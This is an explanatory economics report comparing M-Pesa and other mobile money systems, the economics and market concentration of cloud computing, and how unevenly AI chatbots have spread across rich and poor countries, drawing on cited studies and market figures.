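Experiments elsewhere support the more modest claim that mobile money helps families share income. In Bangladesh, researchers introduced mobile banking to randomly chosen poor rural families with relatives working in the city. The Gates Foundation reports that relatives sent home 28 percent more money and that migration rose by 35 percent. Rural families consumed more, but the migrants reported worse health. In Mozambique, economists brought mobile money to randomly chosen rural areas. Households there coped better with shocks, but more people left and investment in farming fell.

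### Who earned from it

Bateman and colleagues also argue that M-Pesa extracts wealth from poor Kenyans for foreign shareholders. When they wrote, Vodafone owned 40 percent of Safaricom, the Kenyan government 35 percent and mainly foreign investors the remaining 25 percent. If Safaricom had paid out its entire 2019 profit of $620 million, Vodafone would have received $248 million, the government $217 million and the other investors $155 million. Most of that would have gone to foreigners, but a large share to the Kenyan state. The $620 million also includes profits from calls and data, and it excludes agents' commissions and whatever customers saved by not carrying cash across the country. Safaricom's ownership is still contested, and in September 2026 Kenya's High Court declared the sale of a stake to Vodacom unlawful.

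Agents' earnings are less secure than shareholders', because customers can increasingly pay shops directly or use an app. *Why banks are slowly winning the turf war against mobile money* (Kajilwa) reports that mobile money transactions fell by 30 percent in 2025 as Kenyans moved away from channels that rely on agents. The number of registered agents fell by 5.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to about 568,000.

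For years Safaricom had almost no competition in mobile money. It held 98.8 percent of subscriptions in early 2020 (Gilbert, *M-Pesa has almost 99% market share in Kenya*, 2020). Its share was still 97.1 percent in June 2023 but fell to 93.4 percent a year later (Mwanaspoti, *Airtel Money market share grows two-fold, M-Pesa dips*). By December 2025 it was down to 89 percent, and nearly all the rest belonged to Airtel Money, run by a rival phone company (Mwanaspoti, *Safaricom grip loosens as Airtel, Starlink gain ground in key segments*). Safaricom's share was 88.8 percent in June 2026 (Techweez, *Mobile Money Accounts Hit 54 Million as M-Pesa Holds 88.8% Share*, 2026).

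M-Pesa kept growing while its share fell. Multiplying the shares by the total number of subscriptions gives these approximate figures:

| | June 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All mobile money subscriptions | 38 million | 54 million |
| M-Pesa's share | 97.1% | 88.8% |
| M-Pesa subscriptions | 37 million | 48 million |
| Rivals' subscriptions | 1 million | 6 million |

M-Pesa therefore gained about two thirds of the new subscriptions. Kenya now has slightly more mobile money accounts than people, so many of Airtel's customers probably have an M-Pesa account too. Share of subscriptions is also a poor measure of how much money each company handles. *Competition and Regulation of Mobile Money Platforms in Africa* (Paelo, 2025) puts M-Pesa's share at only about 60 percent in December 2023, when the regulator's count of subscriptions put it at about 97 percent.

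### Fees and interoperability

Safaricom's prices used to discourage customers from leaving M-Pesa. For several years, sending money to another network, such as Airtel, cost about two and a half times as much as sending it to another M-Pesa customer. Someone who switched to Airtel therefore made it more expensive for friends on M-Pesa to send them money.

Kenyan authorities removed several of these barriers. In 2014 they stopped Safaricom from forbidding its agents to work for competitors. Safaricom cut its fees around the same time, when Equity Bank was also about to launch a rival service. The competition authority later negotiated a cut in the fee Safaricom charged other companies to use phone menus, from as much as 10 shillings a session to 1. In April 2018 the networks connected their transfer services, and the extra charge for sending money between them ended. Uganda, by contrast, lost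 a cheaper competitor in 2013, when Airtel bought Warid and then raised its prices to match those of the market leader, MTN.

Safaricom's share was still nearly 99 percent two years after the networks connected, so interoperability alone did not end its dominance. TechCabal's *M-PESA’s market share drops for sixth straight quarter* dates the decline from 2022, when interoperability expanded to payments in shops, but M-Pesa's share hardly moved until late 2023. Airtel also had to offer a better service. It made transfers between its own customers free in 2020, and by early 2025 it charged 11 shillings to send 1,000 to another network, compared with 13 at M-Pesa. It also recruited more agents, including through a supermarket chain.

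Agents are still an advantage for Safaricom. In early 2025 its M-Pesa service had 299,000 of Kenya's 417,000 agents. Agents are now allowed to work for several companies, but Kenya had not yet required every agent to serve every company's customers. A person who receives money on Airtel still has to find an Airtel agent to withdraw it as cash.

### India and Brazil

India and Brazil built shared payment systems that no phone company owns. UPI, which the National Payments Corporation of India launched in 2016, moves money between bank accounts. The customer chooses an app, which sends the payment instruction to the bank. Customers can pay people who use other apps, and can switch apps without moving any money. Many Indians skipped payment cards but not bank accounts. A government program had opened hundreds of millions of accounts, and UPI made them useful on a phone.

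Two apps dominate UPI, India's instant payment system. PhonePe, which the American retailer Walmart controls, and Google Pay together handled about four fifths of payments in 2025, according to the National Payments Corporation's monthly figures. In 2020 the corporation announced a 30 percent limit on each app's share of payments, but it has repeatedly postponed the limit, most recently to the end of 2026. Both apps spent heavily to attract customers early. The government abolished merchant fees for ordinary UPI payments in 2020, which made payments cheap for shops but gave smaller companies little reason to enter the market.

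PhonePe's position is still weaker than M-Pesa's was. It doesn't hold its customers' bank deposits, it can't charge them extra for paying someone on Google Pay, and an unhappy customer can install another app in minutes. Interoperability has limited what the leading apps can do with their market share, although a few companies still hold most of the market.

Brazil's central bank launched Pix in 2020, runs it, and sets its rules. It required every bank or payment company with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join and made payments free for individuals. Brazilians mostly use Pix through the app of their own bank or payment company, so payments are spread among several large banks and newer firms such as Nubank and Mercado Pago, whereas PhonePe and Google Pay dominate UPI. Kenya's central bank is now planning its own fast payment system to link banks and mobile money.

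### How far AI resembles mobile money

A chatbot shares some of M-Pesa's advantages. It runs on phones that many people already own, and it can do some of the work of scarce advisers, just as M-Pesa did some of the work of scarce bank branches.

M-Pesa works on the simplest phone, while most chatbots need an internet connection. In March 2026, 36 percent of the phones on Kenya's networks were still basic ones without smartphone functions, according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Third Quarter Sector Statistics Report for the Financial Year 2025/2026* (2026). M-Pesa also does a simple job, and anyone can check whether the money arrived, whereas a farmer who gets wrong advice from a chatbot may not find out until harvest.

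Each new M-Pesa user makes the service more useful to others, which helped it reach nearly everyone and then made it hard to leave. But a chatbot's usefulness depends little on how many other people use it, which should make it easier to switch to a competitor, at least until the chatbot holds a firm's records or runs its daily work.

M-Pesa also needed masts, a license and hundreds of thousands of agents in Kenya, so some of the money stayed in the country and the authorities had a company they could regulate. An AI company can serve Kenyans from a data center abroad without employing anyone in Kenya.

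## Cloud computing and the choice to rent

Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, long before chatbots. By 2025 such cloud computing handled 36 percent of computing work, the same share as machines on firms' own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. Economists have therefore had time to measure who gained from cloud computing.

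### How renting changes the costs

A firm that wants its own servers has to buy them before it knows how much it will use them. A cloud customer instead rents virtual machines, which are portions of a provider's servers that behave like separate computers. It typically pays by the minute, so the fixed cost of equipment becomes a running cost that rises and falls with use.

Suppose a server costs $30,000, lasts three years, costs $5,000 a year to run and can handle 100 units of work. A cloud provider charges $300 a year for each unit. A start-up needs 10 units in its first year, 30 in its second and 80 in its third, if it survives that long. An established firm needs 90 units every year.

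| | Own a server | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that closes after one year | $35,000 | $3,000 |
| Start-up that survives three years | $45,000 | $36,000 |
| Established firm buying a server, three years | $45,000 | $81,000 |
| Established firm that already has a new server, three years | $15,000 | $81,000 |

Renting matters most to the start-up that closes. It spent $3,000 on rent, while owning would have cost it $15,000 even if it could resell the server for $20,000. The start-up that survives also saves money by renting over the three years. But its rent in the third year is $24,000, compared with an average of $15,000 a year for owning a server, so by then it may want to buy one.

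Renting is cheaper when a firm's average use is below

(F/T + m) / p,

where F is the price of the server, T is its life in years, m is its yearly running cost and p is the yearly rent per unit. Here the threshold is 50 units, or half the server's capacity. For a firm that has already bought the server, F no longer counts and the threshold falls to about 17 units, so legacy systems slow the move to renting much as old factories slowed electrification.

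### Young firms in Britain

Firms that use the cloud tend to grow faster than others, but this may be because well-run firms both grow faster and adopt new tools sooner. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2023) tried to isolate the effect of the cloud by using the arrival of fiber broadband in the UK as an instrument, meaning something that affects a firm's growth only by changing whether the firm uses the cloud.

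Fiber is a plausible instrument because cloud users have to upload data as well as download it, and uploads were slow on older broadband. Between 2009 and 2014, engineers equipped about 30 percent of telephone exchanges for fiber. Copper wire still connected most customers to the street cabinet, and speed fell with distance, from about 80 megabits per second at 200 meters to 17 at two kilometers. Firms had not chosen their addresses to get faster fiber, since some exchange sites date from the nineteenth century.

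The estimation has two steps:

C = a + b₁F + b₂(F × D) + controls + error

y = c + βĈ + controls + error.

In the first step, C is 1 if a firm uses the cloud and 0 if not, F shows whether its exchange had fiber a year earlier, and D is its distance from the exchange in kilometers. A firm right beside a newly equipped exchange was about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the cloud, and this effect shrank by about 3 points with each kilometer of distance. In the second step, Ĉ is the cloud use that the first step predicts, y is an outcome such as the logarithm of employment, and β is the effect of the cloud. The controls include a separate constant for each firm, so the method relies on changes within firms over time. DeStefano and colleagues estimated β separately for young firms, which were at most ten years old in 2008, and for older incumbents.

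The data cover 8,251 firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. Among young firms, cloud use raised employment by 14 percent a year and sales by 16 percent a year. Over seven years, that makes employment about 2.6 times what it would otherwise have been, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.4 to 4.7 times. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so the absolute gains were small. Incumbents did not clearly grow, and they closed more sites and opened fewer.

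In a simple comparison without the instrument, employment is only 42 percent higher among young cloud users. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that the firms that adopted the cloud because of fiber were those with the most to gain from it. If so, the larger estimate does not apply to the typical young firm.

They also report that productivity, defined as sales per worker, rose in both groups and rose more in young firms. This result is less secure, because the gap between the two groups is well within the margin of error. Their estimates for sales and employment also imply the opposite order, with sales per worker rising by about 10 percent in young firms and 24 percent in incumbents. The direct estimates may differ because they used a different count of workers.

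The method would fail if fiber had come first to places where firms were about to grow anyway. DeStefano and colleagues found no sign of this in the years before fiber arrived, and they left out firms that moved. The method would also fail if fiber helped firms in ways other than through the cloud. They found that the arrival of fiber barely predicted the use of several other technologies, including online sales and customer databases. Employment did not clearly change at firms more than a kilometer from an exchange, where fiber was little faster than the older broadband. That suggests speed mattered, but it doesn't show whether firms benefited from the cloud or from other uses of a fast connection, such as video calls.

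Two details complicate the idea that the cloud favors newcomers. Young firms gained more from it than incumbents did, but a smaller share of them used it, averaging 17 percent over the three years of data compared with 24 percent of incumbents. The study also excluded firms founded after 2008, so even its youngest firms were about seven years old by the end of the data.

### New and old factories in the United States

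In *Economies Before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2024) studied newer businesses using data on more than 26,000 American manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014. They counted a plant as young for its first five years. They compared each plant's spending on rented computer services with the value of the computers it owned, allowing for labor, materials and other equipment.

Young plants that spent more on rented services produced more from the same inputs, while older plants on average gained little or nothing. At a young plant, doubling this spending was associated with about half a percent more sales. The average young plant spent only $20,000 on these services and had sales of $30 million, so an extra $20,000 in spending was associated with almost $150,000 in extra sales. Rented services are unlikely to be the only cause of such a large difference, although the result also held when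 Jin and McElheran compared each plant with its own past.

Owning computers was associated with higher productivity at plants of all ages. But young plants were more likely to close if they built up their own computers, and less likely to if they spent more on rented services. As plants aged, the benefit of renting faded and ownership became more valuable, with diminishing returns from about 18 to 20 years. Managers of a mature plant know what it needs and can tailor its own systems to its work, whereas competitors can rent the same services.

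Jin and McElheran attribute the advantage of renting mainly to uncertainty rather than to a lack of money. New plants owned by existing firms also benefited, but only in industries that were new to the owner. About 70 percent of the young plants belonged to firms with more than one plant. So incumbents, too, can use rented computing to try something new without committing themselves.

Their measure of rented services also includes advice, training and older kinds of outsourcing. But young plants' gains from renting appeared only after 2009, when cloud services had become good enough for ordinary businesses, which suggests that the cloud caused much of the change.

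### Renting computers without wasting them

A firm that rents its computers still has to learn how to use them. A virtual machine costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so a careless customer pays for capacity it doesn't need. *Firm Productivity and Learning in the Digital Economy* (Brand, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) measures this waste using records of more than a billion virtual machines that nearly 100,000 firms rented from one global provider. It counts a machine as wasteful if the firm never used it, or if a smaller machine could have handled its busiest moment in a week.

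Even within the same industry, firms at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 3.5 times as efficient as firms at the 10th. The more efficient firms reduced their computing use more at weekends and were more than twice as likely to notice an idle machine and shut it down. If every firm below the 80th percentile had risen to that level, customers would have needed 21 percent less computing power.

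New customers became 33 percent more efficient in their first year and 44 percent more efficient by the end of their fourth year, after which the average firm stopped improving. In this respect, a late start does not put a firm permanently behind. The least efficient firms at the start learned fastest, though after a year they had not caught up with those that began more efficient. Brand and colleagues could not see firms' sales or profits, so they measured how well firms used the machines but not how much the firms gained from them.

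### Who rents out the cloud

As many firms began renting computing power, a few companies came to own much of the equipment. Customers worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year earlier. The market shares below come from the analyst firm Synergy Research Group, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
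|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud providers, had a combined market share of 61 percent in 2023 and 63 percent in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Their share was back to 61 percent in 2026, so the market is concentrated but no more so than in 2023. Amazon, the market leader, is losing share. It had more than 32 percent in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025).

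Amazon and Microsoft are stronger in some national markets. In the UK, each has between 30 and 40 percent of a market worth £10.5 billion in 2024 (Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025)), while Google has between 5 and 10 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider in a year, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. Google can still gain share quickly in a growing market by winning new work, even if hardly any existing customers switch.

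Customers stay partly because providers have charged egress fees for moving data out. The technical obstacles may be harder to remove than the fees. A firm that has built its software around one provider's database may have to rewrite that software before leaving, and its staff have to learn a new system. Microsoft's licensing terms also make Microsoft software more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud.

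The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in July 2025 that competition in cloud computing was not working well (CMA's *Summary of final decision* (2025)). It pointed to economies of scale and to the cost of building data centers, which a company can't recover if it leaves the market. Microsoft and AWS both objected (ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*).

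The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it set rules for their conduct, but it did not order the companies to do anything. In 2026 the CMA instead accepted voluntary promises on egress fees and interoperability (Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments*). Among other things, both companies agreed to let UK customers move data out for free when they switch a single service, not only when they leave altogether, according to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

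In October 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to address barriers in cloud services, and that it might still open a full investigation (Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026)). It also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by February 13, 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)). The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching providers.

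Waiving transfer fees may not change much. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that regulators should pay more attention to how the large providers bundle their products. Their argument is persuasive where the main obstacle to leaving is rewriting software, which a fee waiver doesn't make easier.

### Cloud use in rich and poor countries

Firms in poor countries can rent the same virtual machines as firms in California, but far fewer do. Adoption is uneven even within the EU. Eurostat found in 2023 that about 78 percent of Finnish firms with at least ten employees bought cloud services, compared with fewer than 20 percent in Bulgaria and Romania. Comparable surveys of low-income countries are scarce, but spending figures suggest that the gap is wide. The American cloud market is much larger than the entire Asia-Pacific market, according to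 Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3*, although the Asia-Pacific region has many times as many people. Cloud revenue is growing fast in India and South Africa, among other places.

Poor connections may be one reason for the gap. In the British study, firms a kilometer from a telephone exchange saw no clear benefit from fiber, so firms with slower or less reliable connections probably get less out of the cloud too. Price is another obstacle. Renting a server costs about the same wherever the customer is, but that money pays for far more hours of local labor in Uganda than in the United States. A firm with low-paid clerks and an unreliable connection may still be better off with paper records.

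### Does renting AI differ?

In Britain and the United States, renting computing power helped young businesses grow or survive, while computing moved from many firms' server rooms into the data centers of a few large providers. Economies of scale contribute to both, because they make rented computing cheap and make it hard for new providers to enter the market. This doesn't show that young firms elsewhere gained as much, or that customers would have been better off with more but smaller providers.

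Customers face a similar choice with AI models. A start-up can pay for each use of a model and avoid the cost of training one. It can instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, which, as with the server in the example, pays off mainly when use is heavy and steady.

A company that sells access to an AI model can also compete with its customers, as some cloud providers already do. Netflix rents computing from Amazon, which has a competing video service. But Amazon's servers only do computing behind the scenes, such as storing and converting video files, while viewers pay for the films. A language model can do much of the work that a start-up's customers pay for, so its developer can offer a similar product itself. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, sell models to companies that make programming tools and also sell programming tools of their own.

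Sellers of computing, models and applications also increasingly overlap. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time in 2026. Microsoft sells cloud computing, office software and the AI assistant Copilot. The CMA is looking into how Microsoft bundles its products and the position of Copilot's competitors, according to *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026).

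Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for an application that drafts contracts, and pays a model developer $8 of that. The developer spends $4 to run the model. It then launches its own contract tool for $12 a month. If the start-up matches that price, it has $4 left for staff, marketing and other expenses, while the developer has $8. A cloud provider could undercut a customer in the same way, but it would first have to build the customer's product, and a model developer may already have most of it.

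If the start-up can switch to a rival model that does the job for $5, it keeps $7 of the $12. Changing models can be easier than moving a database, because most language models accept the same plain-text instructions, but the start-up still has to test the new model on its own contracts. The start-up may also know things that the developer doesn't, such as how local courts interpret a particular clause.

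## Chatbot use across countries since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website on November 30, 2022. Within six months, about half of its traffic came from middle-income countries, according to the World Bank. Steam engines and electricity took decades to reach most of those countries.

By April 2025, however, about 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank. In low-income countries the share was only 0.7 percent. Middle-income countries came in between, with 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and 5.8 percent in the upper-middle-income group. Middle-income countries can still produce as much traffic as high-income countries, despite their lower shares, because about three quarters of the world's people live in them. The upper-middle-income figure also misses most chatbot use in China, the largest country in that group,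 because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there and people use Chinese chatbots instead.

These percentages cover only people who are online, so they understate the gap for the poorest countries. In 2024 about 27 percent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 93 percent in high-income countries, according to the UN's telecommunications agency. ChatGPT users therefore made up about 0.2 percent of the whole population in low-income countries and 23 percent in high-income ones. Lack of internet access can't be the only reason for the gap, since even among people online the rate was about 36 times higher in high-income countries.

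### Counting the users

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history, with more than 1.2 billion people using AI tools in less than three years. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) notes that the internet took around five years to reach the rate of use that AI reached in two. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because the internet's first users had to buy computers and connections, while most chatbot users already had both.

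Estimates of how many people use generative AI vary widely. The World Bank's *Making AI work*, a blog post from June 2026, says that more than 3 billion people use it every month. Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter of 2026 implies about 1 billion users of working age. The higher figure may be a count of visits rather than people. The post links to earlier World Bank research, which counted nearly 3 billion monthly visits to AI tools in March 2024, from hundreds of millions of users.

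Microsoft publishes the most detailed comparison of countries. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. To do this, it takes usage data that its software sends back (telemetry) and adjusts them for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices and operating systems. According to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), the data come mainly from Windows computers and Microsoft products such as Bing and Copilot. They capture only part of the use on Apple devices. Microsoft also lacked consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran, though it published estimates for them.

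The heavy reliance on Windows matters most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone. Suppose a country has 10 million people of working age, of whom 6 million are online, but only 1 million of those use a Windows computer. Telemetry shows that 30 percent of the Windows users use AI. If the other 5 million internet users do so at the same rate, the country has 1.8 million AI users, or 18 percent of its working-age population. If they do so at half that rate, the share is 10.5 percent. They might also use AI at a higher rate than the Windows users, for instance through the assistant Meta has built into WhatsApp. Microsoft's adjustments may be sensible, but they rest on assumptions about people it mostly can't observe.

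The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. It therefore shows how widely people use AI but not how intensively, which is the other half of depth of use.

The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published in June 2026, uses a different method and finds broadly similar results for rich countries. It estimates how many people visit the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In the countries of the Global Partnership on AI, most of them rich, average use rose from about 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. Singapore came first with 63 percent, close to Microsoft's 60.9 percent for late 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the OECD's is a share of the whole population, including children and pensioners. The OECD also warns that its estimates are less reliable for small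 countries and leave out AI built into other software.

### The gap in points and as a ratio

Microsoft divides the world into the Global North, broadly the advanced economies, and the Global South, broadly the emerging and developing ones. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and those for the first quarter of 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, reports the second-quarter results.

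| | North | South | World | Gap (points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points grew every time, by more than 25% in total. The ratio rose only slightly over the whole period, and its small fall in the latest quarter could be due to rounding.

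Microsoft said in its report on early 2026 that use was growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, which is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3). The South started from a lower level, so the difference in relative growth was much smaller. The number of users per 100 people rose by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the second quarter, relative growth was slightly faster in the South.

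An optimist can also point out that about two thirds of all AI users live in the South. This estimate follows from the three percentages for the second quarter of 2026, which are consistent only if about a fifth of the world's working-age people live in the North. If use in the South keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in 2028, a delay of about three years, which is very short by historical standards.

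Whether a widening gap is bad news depends on what happens later. In this invented example, a follower takes exactly the same path as the leader, three years behind.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Gap (points) | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3% | 7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 60% | 30% | 30 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 80% | 60% | 20 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 85% | 80% | 5 | 1.1 |

The gap in points more than quadruples in six years and then nearly disappears. So a growing gap is normal while a technology is spreading, even if the follower eventually catches up. The ratio is more informative, because in this example it falls from the start. In Microsoft's data, the ratio has not clearly begun to fall. It is too early to tell whether this means the South will level off below the North, as it did with cars and landlines, because the ratio falls slowly at first and fewer than 30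 percent of people in the North use AI.

### Inventing AI and using it

The United Arab Emirates led Microsoft's ranking of AI use in the first quarter of 2026 with 70.1 percent, and reached 73.3 percent in the second. The United States, which develops most of the frontier models, ranked only 21st in both quarters, with 31.3 percent and then 33.0 percent.

Microsoft credits the UAE's government, which appointed a minister for AI in 2017 and used AI in public services years before ChatGPT. Microsoft also cites a survey in which about 67 percent of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States. The UAE has other advantages that are harder to copy. It is rich and urban, and most of its residents are foreigners who came to work.

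The United States can still benefit from AI despite its place in the ranking. It has about ten times as many AI users as the UAE because its population is much larger. American companies also sell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around the world, so they earn money from users in the UAE regardless of how many Americans use chatbots.

The UAE is a rich country, so its success is not an example of a poor country leapfrogging richer ones. All ten countries with the largest percentage-point gains in the second half of 2025 were high-income economies. Still, some poorer countries have usage rates similar to those of rich ones. South Africa's rate was 23.1 percent in early 2026, according to IT-Online, slightly ahead of Japan's. Jordan's rate was 27.0 percent in late 2025, almost level with Finland's.

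Finland also had the same rate as Bulgaria, 27.3 percent, even though Finnish firms are about four times as likely to buy cloud services. A person in Sofia can use a chatbot without waiting for an employer to modernize its computers. This is the best evidence that individuals can skip a stage of technology when they adopt AI, although both countries are EU members where nearly everyone has electricity and most people are online.

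### What people do with it

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes an index that compares how much different countries use its chatbot:

index = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of working-age people.

An index of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population in the countries covered. India accounted for 7.2 percent of use in August 2025 but had about 27 percent of that population, so its index was 0.27.

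| Country | Anthropic index, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

Use per working-age person was therefore about 35 times as high in Israel as in Nigeria. Microsoft's data show much smaller differences between countries. One reason is that Anthropic counts conversations rather than people, so its index also reflects how heavily each person uses Claude. Another is that Claude is especially popular with programmers, who are a small minority everywhere, particularly in poor countries.

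Appel and colleagues found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person tended to use Claude about 0.7 percent more. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Pessimists can stress that rich countries use far more AI, while optimists can point out that AI use is less unequal than income.

People in different countries also used Claude for different things. Coding made up more than half of Indian use, compared with about a third worldwide. In countries with high use, people asked for help with a wider range of subjects, including education, science and business. These differences may reflect who starts using Claude first rather than how poor a country is. If programmers try it first, coding will dominate wherever few people use Claude, and its share will fall as teachers and accountants join.

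People in countries with low use more often handed Claude a complete task, while those in countries with high use more often asked for explanations or worked on something together with it. The difference remained after Appel and colleagues adjusted for differences in the mix of tasks. They suggest that if the countries that use AI most also gain most in productivity, AI could reverse the recent tendency of poorer economies to catch up. But usage data alone can't show who gains more, and handing over a whole task may save more time than discussing it.

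A later edition of the index, from January 2026, found no clear sign that low-use countries were catching up. It also found that people in poorer countries used Claude relatively often for coursework, while those in richer countries used it more for work and personal matters. Microsoft's data for the second quarter of 2026 show a similar pattern. Nam reports that users in the South focused more on learning and new skills, while those in the North more often used AI for shopping, searching for information and getting feedback. If students in poorer countries do learn more this way, their earnings will reflect it only years later.

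### Electricity, internet access and schooling

Microsoft attributes the gap between North and South to a lack of electricity, internet connections and digital skills.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Access to electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use of the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use of AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

By a rough calculation, giving the South the North's level of internet access would close about half of the gap in AI use. Dividing AI use by internet use gives about 31 AI users per 100 internet users in the North and 23 in the South. If the South matched the North's internet access and its new internet users took up AI at the same rate as existing ones, AI use there would rise from 15.4 to about 21 percent. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated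 than those online. The calculation is also partly circular, because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use.

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics they need to use AI. About 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa live without electricity, and they make up most of the world's total.

Poor schooling takes longer to fix than a missing internet connection. The World Bank, UNICEF and other organizations estimated in 2022 that about 70 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read and understand a simple text. A voice chatbot can help people who read poorly, but they still have to judge whether its answers make sense. Education also affects who uses AI within a country. World Bank research on traffic to AI tools found that users were disproportionately young, highly educated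 and male.

### The price of a subscription

The basic versions of most chatbots are free, so price seldom stops people from trying one, but it limits how much they can use the better models. A standard ChatGPT subscription has long cost $20 a month in the United States, or $240 a year. Average annual income per person in 2024 was about $84,000 in the United States and $2,700 in India. The World Bank counted a country as low-income if the average was $1,135 or less.

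| | $240 as a share of average annual income |
|---|---|
| United States | 0.3% |
| India | 9% |
| Low-income country | 21% or more |

Sellers can reduce this barrier by charging less in poorer countries. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper subscription in India for 399 rupees a month, about 2 percent of average income, and a few months later it offered Indians a free year of it. Such offers can win a company customers early, but they leave users exposed to a price rise once they depend on the service.

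Competition also makes chatbots easier to get in poor countries. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot that doesn't require a credit card, which many people in those countries lack. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It also noted that DeepSeek's partners, including the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, had promoted the chatbot there, so price was not the only reason.

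### Languages

Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba in Nigeria and Benin, but language models make more mistakes in it than in English because their training text contains far less of it. On a translated set of multiple-choice exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 62 percent correctly in Yoruba in 2024, compared with 89 percent in English. A year later, GPT-5 scored about 81 percent in Yoruba but about 91 percent in Spanish.

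Language also affects cost. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and companies that build applications usually pay by the token. A sentence in a less common language often needs more tokens because developers choose them to suit the most common text. Researchers at Oxford found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer systems have reduced the difference. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it said the model needed 4.4 times fewer tokens than its predecessor for a sample in Gujarati, an Indian language.

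South Korea is Microsoft's main example of how chatbot use grows when models get better at a language. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. Over roughly the same period, Koreans took up chatbots faster than people in any other large economy. About 26 percent of working-age Koreans used AI in the first half of 2025 and 40.6 percent a year later, which moved the country from 25th place to 12th in AI use.

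Microsoft acknowledges that better Korean was not the only change. The government promoted AI in schools and public services. In the spring of 2025, millions of Koreans also tried ChatGPT to make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. The craze came from GPT-4o, the same model that had improved so much in Korean, so the two effects are hard to separate. But pictures alone can't explain the rise, because the number of users kept climbing for a year after the craze.

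In Japan the timing is less clear. GPT-3.5 scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a common test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. By August 2025, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder version of the test. Microsoft's estimate of Japanese use then rose by 3.4 points in early 2026, more than twice the global gain. But the OECD team found that use in Japan had already more than doubled during 2025. Because the two measures disagree about when use took off, neither can firmly link the rise to the release of a particular model.

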